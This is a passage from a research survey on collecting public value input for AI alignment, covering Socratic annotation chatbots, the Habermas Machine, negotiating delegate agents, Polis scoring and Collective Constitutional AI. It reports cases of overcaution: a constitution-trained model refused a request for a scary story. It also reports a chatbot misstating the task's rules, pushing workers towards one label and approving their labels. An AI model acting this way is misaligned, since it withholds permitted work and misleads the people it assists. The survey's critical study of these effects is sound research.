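The difference on sarcasm could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the chatbot, because the earlier workers came from another platform and didn't discuss labels that too few people had disagreed about. Every worker in the new study talked to the chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of its questions from the effect of taking a second look.

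The gain in accuracy rests on only 71 labels, of which 38 were correct before the conversation and 46 after it. All of the improvement came from sentences that did *not* show the relationship, where correct labels rose from 20 to 29. On the other sentences, they fell from 18 to 17. Across the whole task about places, 24 of the 31 workers who switched labels switched to "not expressed". Always giving that answer would have been correct about 63% of the time, so a general push towards "no" could account for most of the gain.

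The transcripts give some reason to suspect such a push. The chatbot occasionally told workers that a sentence had to state the relationship outright, although the rules also allowed it to be implied, and some workers changed their labels because of this. Khadar and colleagues report that the chatbot more often corrected misunderstandings of the task. But the same mistake would have lowered accuracy with a different mix of sentences, and nobody could have detected it from the scores if the workers had been annotating values.

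The rise in confidence is also a mixed result. The most common kind of chatbot message approved the worker's label. One worker felt surer because the chatbot had understood the explanation, which does not show that other people would understand it, as the worker assumed. Two annotators who mean different things by "biased" could each explain themselves to a chatbot, receive its approval and become more confident without learning that they disagree.

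The method is cheaper than a group discussion mainly because participants don't have to wait for each other. The study took about 20 minutes per person and paid $5. Participants spent 15 minutes labelling and discussing two texts, or about 7.5 minutes per text, which is still 15 times as long as a 30-second label.

Khadar and colleagues also warn that if a team sends only unusual labels to the chatbot, annotators with minority views would do more work for the same pay, while answering questions from a model whose training data mostly reflects majority views. They suggest either paying for the extra time or giving every annotator the same chance of a conversation with the chatbot, and keeping some discussion between people.

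### One person's meaning of "respectful"

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method that uses a conversation with software to produce a reward model for a single person. In the main study, people defined "respectful" behaviour for an AI agent that picks apples on a small grid, where it and three other agents each own an orchard.

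1. The person watches a few varied examples of the agent's behaviour and explains whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features matter to the person, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether the agent picks up garbage.
3. The person corrects the guess, considers the suggestions, and can go back and explain the examples again.
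4. The software finds the new example that it is least certain about and asks for the person's opinion.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge any further behaviour.

To find an uncertain example, the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible verdicts:

$$U = 1 - \lvert p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}} \rvert$$

If the model gives 55% and 45%, *U* is 0.9 and the example is worth asking about. If it gives 95% and 5%, *U* is only 0.1.

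The 21 participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people relied on the same set. In the 2025 version, Blair and colleagues report that the finished models predicted a person's later judgments with 68% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Without the reflective questions, accuracy was 59%. A small neural network trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing, while networks trained on one person each reached 59% with 1/21 of the data. This is good evidence that pooling labels can destroy their meaning, since all the participants had judged the same examples with the same word.

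Pooling did much better in a second study, in which nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Their views were more alike than in the first study, and a pooled network reached 77%, compared with 65% for the models built from conversations. When people largely agree and labels are plentiful, a conversation may not be worth the time, which averaged 16 minutes per participant in the first study and 18 in the second.

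Some participants changed their definition of respect after reading the software's suggestions. They may have noticed something they cared about or adopted an idea because the software suggested it. The higher accuracy doesn't show which happened, because people who had adopted a suggestion would also apply it when labelling the test examples. The reflective questions also gave the model more text to learn from, which could have raised accuracy even if nobody had reflected.

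This system protects minority views because each person gets a separate model. But the 21 reward models do not provide a shared axis, and a company that wants one chatbot for all its users would still have to combine them. Blair and colleagues leave the method of combining them to later work on voting rules.

### Preparing people to talk to each other

AI can also question people before they meet, leaving the discussion itself to humans. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Everyone read about a US policy, such as police use of live facial recognition in public, and gave an opinion. In about a third of the groups, each member then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how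 an opponent might reason. In another third, people answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text.

The researchers scored the discussions on an established index that gives higher scores for justified claims, respect for counterarguments and attempts to find agreement. About 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit came from groups whose members had disagreed at the start, while groups whose members were all on the same side of the issue showed no measurable gain.

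Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparison in the Socratic chatbot study. However, the language model that questioned the participants also scored the transcripts, and people who had just spent seven minutes with it may have picked up a style of argument that it rates highly. Li and colleagues found the scores consistent with those of a second model and with human ratings of 108 messages, so a learned style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

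Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that scores such as this index capture how people talk, not whether they reason together. People can be polite and argue well without noticing that they are using "fairness" in two senses.

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than the others did. By the end of the discussion, that advantage was no longer detectable. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had prompted people to imagine a discussion, and that the real one then gave everybody else a similar benefit. For annotators who will meet anyway, the chatbot is therefore a way to improve the meeting rather than replace it.

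People who used the chatbot also changed their opinions earlier. After using it, 30% changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% after writing and 17% after the video, but the total amount of change by the end was about the same in all three conditions. Discussion brought the two most distant members of a group closer by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot condition, 0.45 in the writing condition and 0.37 in the video condition. The trial didn't test whether people came closer because they understood each other or because someone had given up a considered view.

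### How the Habermas Machine works

In AI mediation, people write to a system that drafts a common statement for them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Group members never communicated directly with each other.

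1. Each of about five people privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, judging by that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
5. The members ranked the drafts they saw, and the same rule picked a winner. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) puts the number of drafts at four.
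6. Each member privately criticised the winner, the system wrote revised statements, and the members voted again.

A question took about 15 minutes. The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, starts with the majority on each pair of statements. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule looks at chains of victories, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest one:

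$$S(X,Y) = \max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y} \;\; \min_{\text{steps}} \; (\text{votes for the winning side})$$

Statement X ranks above Y if *S*(X,Y) is larger than *S*(Y,X).

Suppose three people rank three statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of five, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of four, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, so it wins. In effect, the rule overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle.

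The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, so paraphrases can't distort the result as they can with a Borda count.

The AI mediator therefore includes a majority vote. If four of five members prefer one statement to every alternative, that statement wins however much the fifth dislikes it. The fifth member can influence the outcome only by writing an opinion or critique that the first model works into the drafts. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to its statements' high ratings.

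Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms a professional. Outside readers found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but their judgments of whether the minority's view was included did not differ significantly.

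### Minority views in the group statements

To measure the influence of minorities, Tessler and colleagues turned opinions and statements into embeddings and placed each on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Suppose the majority's average position is 1 and the minority's is −1. A statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 lies at 0.42, and one that gives it 0.36 lies at 0.28, slightly closer to the minority than the first.

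On average, minorities made up 29% of their groups, and the initial statements weighted their views in proportion. The statements revised after the critiques gave those views extra weight, and participants chose them over the initial ones about two thirds of the time. Inviting objections to a draft seems to be a good way to include minority views, and an annotation team could do this without AI.

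However, the measure records which side a statement leans towards, but not whose reasons it contains. If Amira, who objected to purely American evidence, agreed with the majority about rent control itself, the group's statement could omit her concern without changing its position on the line. Even as a measure of sides, the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

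Statements can give a minority view generous space while the number of people who hold it shrinks. Among groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Tessler and colleagues found no such convergence when people only read each other's opinions.

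A plain summary gives minorities less protection. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) concludes that 18 language models systematically under-represented minority positions when summarising up to 300 opinions on each of ten questions. A smaller model trained on human ratings scored the summaries. Its scores matched people's judgments better than those of general-purpose models, but the correlation was still only moderate, at about 0.48.

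### Criticism of AI mediation

Some critics object to the goal of the Habermas Machine as well as its methods. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in how they communicate, and that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. These criticisms share the view that approval of a statement isn't enough, and that people should also be able to trace how the system used their words and contest the result.

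Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint about consensus. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. Such a statement would be useful for value annotation because it resembles a record of meta-agreement. But the system selects whatever it predicts people will rank highly, and a vague statement can please everyone. For example, "The answer should be balanced" would probably rank highly but give a developer almost no guidance.

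In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups might get short, bland statements. They also warn that the model may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English or express themselves less clearly, and the simulated election would then miscount their votes. One remedy they propose is to show participants their predicted rankings and let them correct them. This would restore some of what a conversation provides, because people could see when their views had been misinterpreted.

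To involve 1,000 people, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all the clusters combined. Participants could inspect the statements at each level, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But a view held by one person at every table, and so by 100 people in total, could disappear in the first round. Grouping people with similar concerns at some tables would help, although somebody would have to identify those concerns first.

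Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet may miss the trust and empathy that can grow in person. People who never meet also avoid the pressure to please others that distorts many discussions, but they can't ask each other what a word means. If a member objects to "fair" in a critique, only the system receives the objection, and it returns a new draft instead of an explanation from the person who wanted the word.

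### Agents that speak for people

Even if an AI mediator can read 1,000 opinions, 1,000 people still have to write them. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must also keep reading and returning as the discussion develops, so their attention limits the process. Delegation removes most of this work by having an AI agent interview each person once and then represent them in discussions.

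*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 746 people in the United States. Each person took part in three processes for dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. In one, an agent interviewed the person and then negotiated with other agents. In another, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself. In the third, called direct discussion, the person joined a debate in which the other four participants were AI agents playing invented characters.

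People were most satisfied with direct discussion, which averaged 7.6 out of 10, followed by the agents at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The figures come from questionnaires that people filled in after each process. The same calculation gives lower results for the other two measures of satisfaction.

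| Measure | Agents' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The leads are in standard deviations. On fairness, the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion could be due to chance.

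No participant took part in a discussion among people, so these figures don't compare agents with one. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer agents or talking to other humans. They mostly thought their agent had represented them accurately. But people who leave the debate to an agent have less occasion to reconsider. Participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average after the agents' debate and by 15.4 after taking part directly.

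### How an agent gains influence

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates in which the agents represented simulated people. They measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what its simulated person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lvert p_k - g_k \rvert$$

Here *p* is the percentage the person wanted for a priority and *g* is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 for four priorities would have a similarity of 80 if the group gave each 25.

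Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers, and when they spoke later in a round. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those based on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no detectable difference.

The researchers gave the agents aliases and equal turns, which removes much of the advantage that Sanders attributed to high-status speakers. However, a person who knows how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, gets more of what they want. Limiting message length would be an easy correction, but cooperativeness is harder to regulate, because a person with a firm minority view has good reason to want a stubborn agent. These effects come from simulated people, so their size with real people is uncertain. Among the human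 participants, one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and about 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

An earlier stage of the project is more relevant to labels that people write in their own words. The researchers first had agents draft policies in 1,000 debates about controlling large groups of AI agents. Every debate ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers then switched to budgets because budgets force people to give something up. Agents that accept each other's wording so readily are poorly suited to discovering that people use "bias" to mean three different things.

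Flechtner found related problems in 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' opinions started out about a third as varied as those of human participants. To see whether the agents reasoned together, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which comes close to measuring meta-agreement. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their ratings are (*ρ*_C) with how similar their policy rankings are (*ρ*_P):

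$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \operatorname*{average}_{\text{pairs}} \; \lvert \rho_C - \rho_P \rvert$$

If two people's correlations are 0.8 on considerations and 0.6 on policies, the index is 0.6. If both correlations are −0.5, the index is 1, because the two people disagree about policies as much as they disagree about considerations. Successful human assemblies raise the index. The AI groups raised it only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. Giving the agents different characters didn't make them behave like a human group. Agents that have interviewed real people might do better, because they would have more information than an invented character provides.

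### When AI suggests the label

A cheaper use of AI is pre-annotation, in which a model proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. If every annotator sees the same proposal, their labels may become more alike without making it clearer what anyone meant. The experiments above don't test this directly, because none gave annotators a proposed label before they had formed their own view.

These experiments suggest that it is reasonable to worry about AI steering people towards one answer. Khadar and colleagues' chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, yet most of the workers who switched labels in the task about places switched in the same direction. Some of Blair and colleagues' participants took up features that the software had suggested. The trainee annotators in *DeliChess* agreed far more with a set of reference labels after seeing them. Flechtner also cites research in which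 writing with a language model made people's language and cultural expression more uniform. However, Li and colleagues found that their chatbot didn't change the overall direction in which opinions moved, so careful questioning need not steer people towards one answer.

A proper test would show a model's suggested label to a random subset of annotators, then compare how much labels vary with and without the suggestion. It would also need to ask both groups what they meant, since less variation could come from corrected mistakes as easily as from lost minority views. Until a team has run such a test on its own task, it would be prudent to record each annotator's label before showing them the model's.

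## Public-input projects that combine votes, clusters and discussion

Chatbots and AI agents can question people one at a time, but a developer who wants one set of rules for a model still has to combine what hundreds of people say. Several projects have tried to do this since 2023. They show who ends up deciding what people's words mean when there are too many people to meet in one room. They can't show which method works best, because they all mixed methods and nobody designed them as comparisons.

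### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who were representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in earlier pilots had often misunderstood the task.

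Participants used Polis, an open-source platform that governments have also used for public consultations. It shows one short statement at a time, and each person chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

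Voting on Polis is quick. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, found that the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session and that the median session lasted about four minutes. Voting is quick partly because nobody can reply to a statement. A participant who wonders what another person meant by "fair" can only guess, pass, or submit a new statement.

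### How Polis finds groups

Polis groups people who vote alike, so it is a form of annotator clustering. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the steps in *Polis*.

1. The software builds a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
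2. It reduces the table to a flat map by principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which people's votes vary most.
3. It moves people who voted on few statements further from the centre of the map, because the filled-in averages make them look more typical than they may be.
4. It uses k-means to form 100 small clusters, then sorts those into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number with the best silhouette score.

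If *v*ᵢ is a person's row of votes, *v̄* is the average row, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two directions, the person's position on the map is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C_i}}\,\big((v_i-\bar v)\cdot u_1,\;\; (v_i-\bar v)\cdot u_2\big)$$

where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ᵢ is how many of them the person voted on. The correction doubles the distance from the centre for someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100.

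A two-dimensional map shows the broadest divisions. People who disagree with everyone else on three of 275 statements will probably appear among the people they agree with on the other 272, however strongly they feel about the three.

### A score that gives each group a say

Polis then scores each statement by its group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees, and it multiplies the estimates together:

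$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g}{2 + N_g}$$

*N* is the number of votes on the statement in group *g*, and *A* is how many of them were "agree". The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when few members have voted.

Suppose that a conversation has a group of 100 people and a group of ten, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Total agreement | Group score |
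|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 89% | 0.67 |
| B | 100 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 93% | 0.25 |

B wins if every vote counts equally. A wins on the group score, because 91/102 × 9/12 is 0.67, while 101/102 × 3/12 is 0.25. Eight people have in effect blocked a statement that the other 102 support, because the large group's estimate can never exceed 1 and so can't make up for the small group's opposition.

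This protection depends on the ten having a group of their own. Suppose they vote like 40 of the others on most other statements, so the software puts those 50 people in one group and the remaining 60 in another. If support for A is spread evenly among the 100 people outside the ten, the results are as follows.

| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
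| A | 54 of 60 | 44 of 50 | 0.77 |
| B | 60 of 60 | 42 of 50 | 0.81 |

B now wins on both measures, although nobody has changed their vote. The eight people who reject B make up only 16% of their new group, so their votes affect the score much as they would affect a majority vote.

### How many groups there are

Polis always looks for two to five groups. Gelauff found that it reported two in 85 of the 114 conversations with an available count. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes with the same limits, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. This happens because Polis updates its groups while people are still voting and starts each update from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff does not consider either set of groups more correct, and recommends that organisers run their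 own analysis after voting closes.

The number of groups affects the scores too. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.44 if there are five. A fixed cut-off therefore becomes stricter as the software finds more groups.

Some minority statements may get very few votes. Polis picks the next statement at random but gives more weight to those that people have agreed with so far. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted is 121 times as likely to come up as one that everyone rejected, if the two are otherwise alike. If the first ten people to vote on a minority statement belong to the majority, most of its potential supporters may never see it. Gelauff also discovered that a software bug had switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so recent conversations may have shown popular and unpopular statements more evenly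 than their organisers knew.

Other selection rules are possible. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary that a social-choice algorithm selected than by Polis's. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures how poorly a selection of statements represents each political group, and judges consensus on a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. This check would have caught the problem with statement B if the ten people shared a political affiliation. It wouldn't help Amira, because her objection to purely American evidence has no obvious link to a political party.

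### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Polis found two groups in the constitution project, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. But the Collective Intelligence Project had already moderated the statements by itself, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not fulfil. It also reworded some statements. For example, it expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

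To set a cut-off, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They matched the counts to keep the two constitutions comparable and the training predictable, and they acknowledge that there was no single correct threshold.

With two groups, a statement could reach 0.723 with 85% support in each. It could also pass if everyone in the larger group agreed and about 100 people in the smaller group did not. Either group could block a statement that most participants supported, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies disagreements between the groups when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The description is fair for people who disagreed with most of their own group.

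The constitution left out statements that divided the groups, such as one that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. It also left out statements with too little overall support, such as the proposal that AI should not learn the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The constitution doesn't mention these disputes, so a developer who read only the finished text would not learn that they existed.

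Finally, three researchers separately merged statements they thought expressed the same idea, settled their differences by consensus, and turned the results into instructions for choosing between two answers. The constitution had 75 principles.

Some of the mergers changed what people had said. One participant wanted information that reflected both sides of the political spectrum. The researchers combined this with two similar statements into a principle about reflecting "all sides of a situation", which could apply to a scientific question as easily as to an election. They also decided that "The AI must be fair and impartial" covered "The AI should be fair". But someone who thinks fairness means giving extra help to disadvantaged people may have voted for the shorter statement because it didn't mention impartiality. The researchers published a table of these mergers, so outsiders can spot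 such problems, but participants had no chance to object before training.

Anthropic's 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the team debated whether to remove duplicates, since keeping them would have better preserved majority opinion. The team was still unsure afterwards whether it had made the right trade-off.

### Agreement on vague words

Huang and colleagues report that participants mostly agreed. They measured how divided people were about each statement as one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median statement scored 0.25. They suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides.

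A less hopeful explanation is that the statements are vaguely worded. The principles include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anybody would vote against these, and two people can support them while wanting opposite answers. A score that rewards agreement in every group will favour such statements over precise ones. Four principles came from ten statements about objectivity and bias, including "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". CALMA's participants used "bias" for several different complaints, and there is no reason to think that the 1,002 Americans used the word more consistently.

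Huang and colleagues write that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest that future projects show participants examples of a model's behaviour and let them deliberate.

### What the model made of the principles

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. During training, a language model graded pairs of answers by choosing the one that better fitted a principle. Its choices therefore determined what "unbiased" or "respectful" meant in each case.

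| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings come from people's choices between two models, and a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the small difference in harmlessness barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic had reported no significant difference. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially on disability. The public constitution has a principle about accessibility for disabled people that Anthropic's lacked, which may explain the disability result.

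These tests don't measure whether the model behaves as participants wanted, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure this. Their sample conversations give a reason to doubt that it does. Under one principle, the model should choose the response that is "least scary". When a user requested a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other model wrote one. The researchers present the refusal as matching the constitution, and it does match the wording. But the participant who suggested the principle may have been worried about frightening AI and had no objection to scary stories. A follow-up question to the participant could have settled which they meant.

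### An interview before the vote

The Moral Graph project, which OpenAI funded, asked participants follow-up questions. *OpenAI x DFT*, its report on the first trial, describes a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who each spent 15 to 20 minutes on the process.

Each participant read a difficult question someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The participant said how ChatGPT should respond, and a chatbot then asked for personal stories, role models and clarifications to find the value behind that view. For example, a participant might want the girl to talk to a local religious leader. The chatbot would treat this as a rule and look for the reason behind it, perhaps that she should have wise mentors in her life. It wrote up the value as a "values card", which the participant could edit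 until it was right.

Different people often describe similar values, so the project merges similar cards before comparing them. *What are human values* (2024), a later paper on the project, describes the aim as reconciling people's values into a single target for alignment. Merging cards raises the same difficulty as label clustering, though a card gives much more information than a word like "biased", including criteria for judging whether an answer expresses the value. Still, approving a card does not mean approving its combination with someone else's.

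Participants vote on whether a person has become wiser by moving from one value to another, rather than on which value they like best. They read a short story, written by a language model, about someone who has made such a change. In a case about parenting, the person stops concentrating on discipline and tries to encourage the child's curiosity instead. If most voters think the change is wise and few disagree, the project draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applies in a particular context, such as when a user is in distress. The resulting network of values and arrows is the moral graph.

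Disagreement about direction led the project to drop only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes to consider. The report presents this as evidence that Americans agree about values far more than their slogans suggest.

There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The chatbot was meant to find values that many people could share behind phrases such as "My Body, My Choice". That can reveal common ground, but it can also remove the disputed part of a view. The belief that abortion is a woman's right involves more than the value that people have to live with their decisions, and the belief that it is killing involves more than a concern for good mentors. If the cards leave those beliefs out, votes on the cards can't show disagreement about them. The stories may also encourage agreement, because they describe the change from one value to another as something the person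 has learned.

There were also few votes per arrow. Each participant judged three stories, so 500 people cast about 1,500 votes, an average of at most 21 for each of the 71 arrows. A view held by one person in ten would have about two supporters among those voters, too few to stop an arrow from appearing. The minority's value could remain in the graph as a card, but the arrow would mark it as less wise.

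In a survey afterwards, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% said they had gained substantial respect for people on the other side of politics. These results are encouraging for an exercise in which nobody talked to another person. They cover only the process, because the project hadn't yet trained a model on the graph. The researchers expect satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

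A chatbot did most of the interpreting in this project, but participants could correct its interpretations, unlike those of the researchers who merged statements for the public constitution.

### Criteria in people's own words

OpenAI's CoVal dataset records people's preferences between answers and their criteria for a good answer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe collecting the data from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, participants ranked four answers, then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

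They published the criteria in two versions. CoVal-full contains every usable criterion, even when two conflict, with an average of 15.4 per prompt. CoVal-core contains up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. Language models produced CoVal-core by rewriting the criteria and merging those that overlapped, and people reviewed the results.

The difference matters most where participants disagreed. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In CoVal-full, participants on average favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that doesn't scold the manager. CoVal-core omits both and keeps a legal warning, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders, and a rule against job advertisements aimed at men. A developer who used only this version wouldn't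 know that people were concerned about whether the chatbot should condemn the manager.

Merging can also make a criterion less specific. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version is to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The closest criterion in the core version is to mention how polygyny affects gender equality, which an answer could satisfy by listing only benefits.

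CoVal-full also gives some protection to unusual views through its scoring. An answer earns points for every criterion it meets, and for each one the points are

$$\text{average rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of people who rated it}}$$

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average contributes 10 points. So does a criterion that one person writes and rates 10, because nobody else saw it and could lower the average. This favours minorities more than a vote does, though it gives an eccentric request as much weight as a considered one. The average can still hide a conflict over criteria that many people rated. If half of them give 10 and half give −10, the criterion contributes nothing, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

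To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined the rankings, the full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the core version 76%. They conclude that four criteria preserve most of the useful information. But the test compared the scores with the crowd's average ranking, so a criterion that mattered only to a minority could be dropped without affecting the result much.

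Language models interpreted people's words at several points. Before either version existed, they filtered out criteria that seemed unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as one that the model should "be neutral and take a position on one side". This could mean that an answer should describe both sides fairly and then say which has the better evidence. The criterion does look contradictory, but its author could have explained it in a sentence.

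In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to bring out the reasons behind a preference with a system that maps the decisions leading to different answers, such as how to frame a question or what to assume. Some of the 15 participants compared four sample answers to a controversial request and wrote instructions for how an AI should handle it, then wrote instructions again after annotating the map. Participants said the map helped them see which decisions an answer depended on. The method could reveal that two people reject the same answer for different reasons, although participants worked with the software and not with each other.

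### From preferences to a company's rules

OpenAI had already used the same public-input study to review its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants ranked answers without reading the document. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

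OpenAI used two methods to look for changes that would close the gaps. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

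OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy and risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical.

The review focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that their disagreements reveal cultural divides and conflicts between values, but leaves these for later research. It also says that it never showed participants the final proposals, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. That would be easy to fix, since 685 of them returned for the CoVal test.

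### Labels and discussion on the same page

Wikibench, which Kuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the interpretation of differing labels to the people who do the labelling. Wikipedia uses AI tools to find harmful edits, and Wikibench lets the site's editors build a dataset for testing such tools. An editor labels an edit as damaging or not, and as made in good faith or not. Each edit in the dataset has a page that shows every editor's label and a primary label for the whole community. Editors can discuss the edit there and change the primary label, while the individual labels stay visible.

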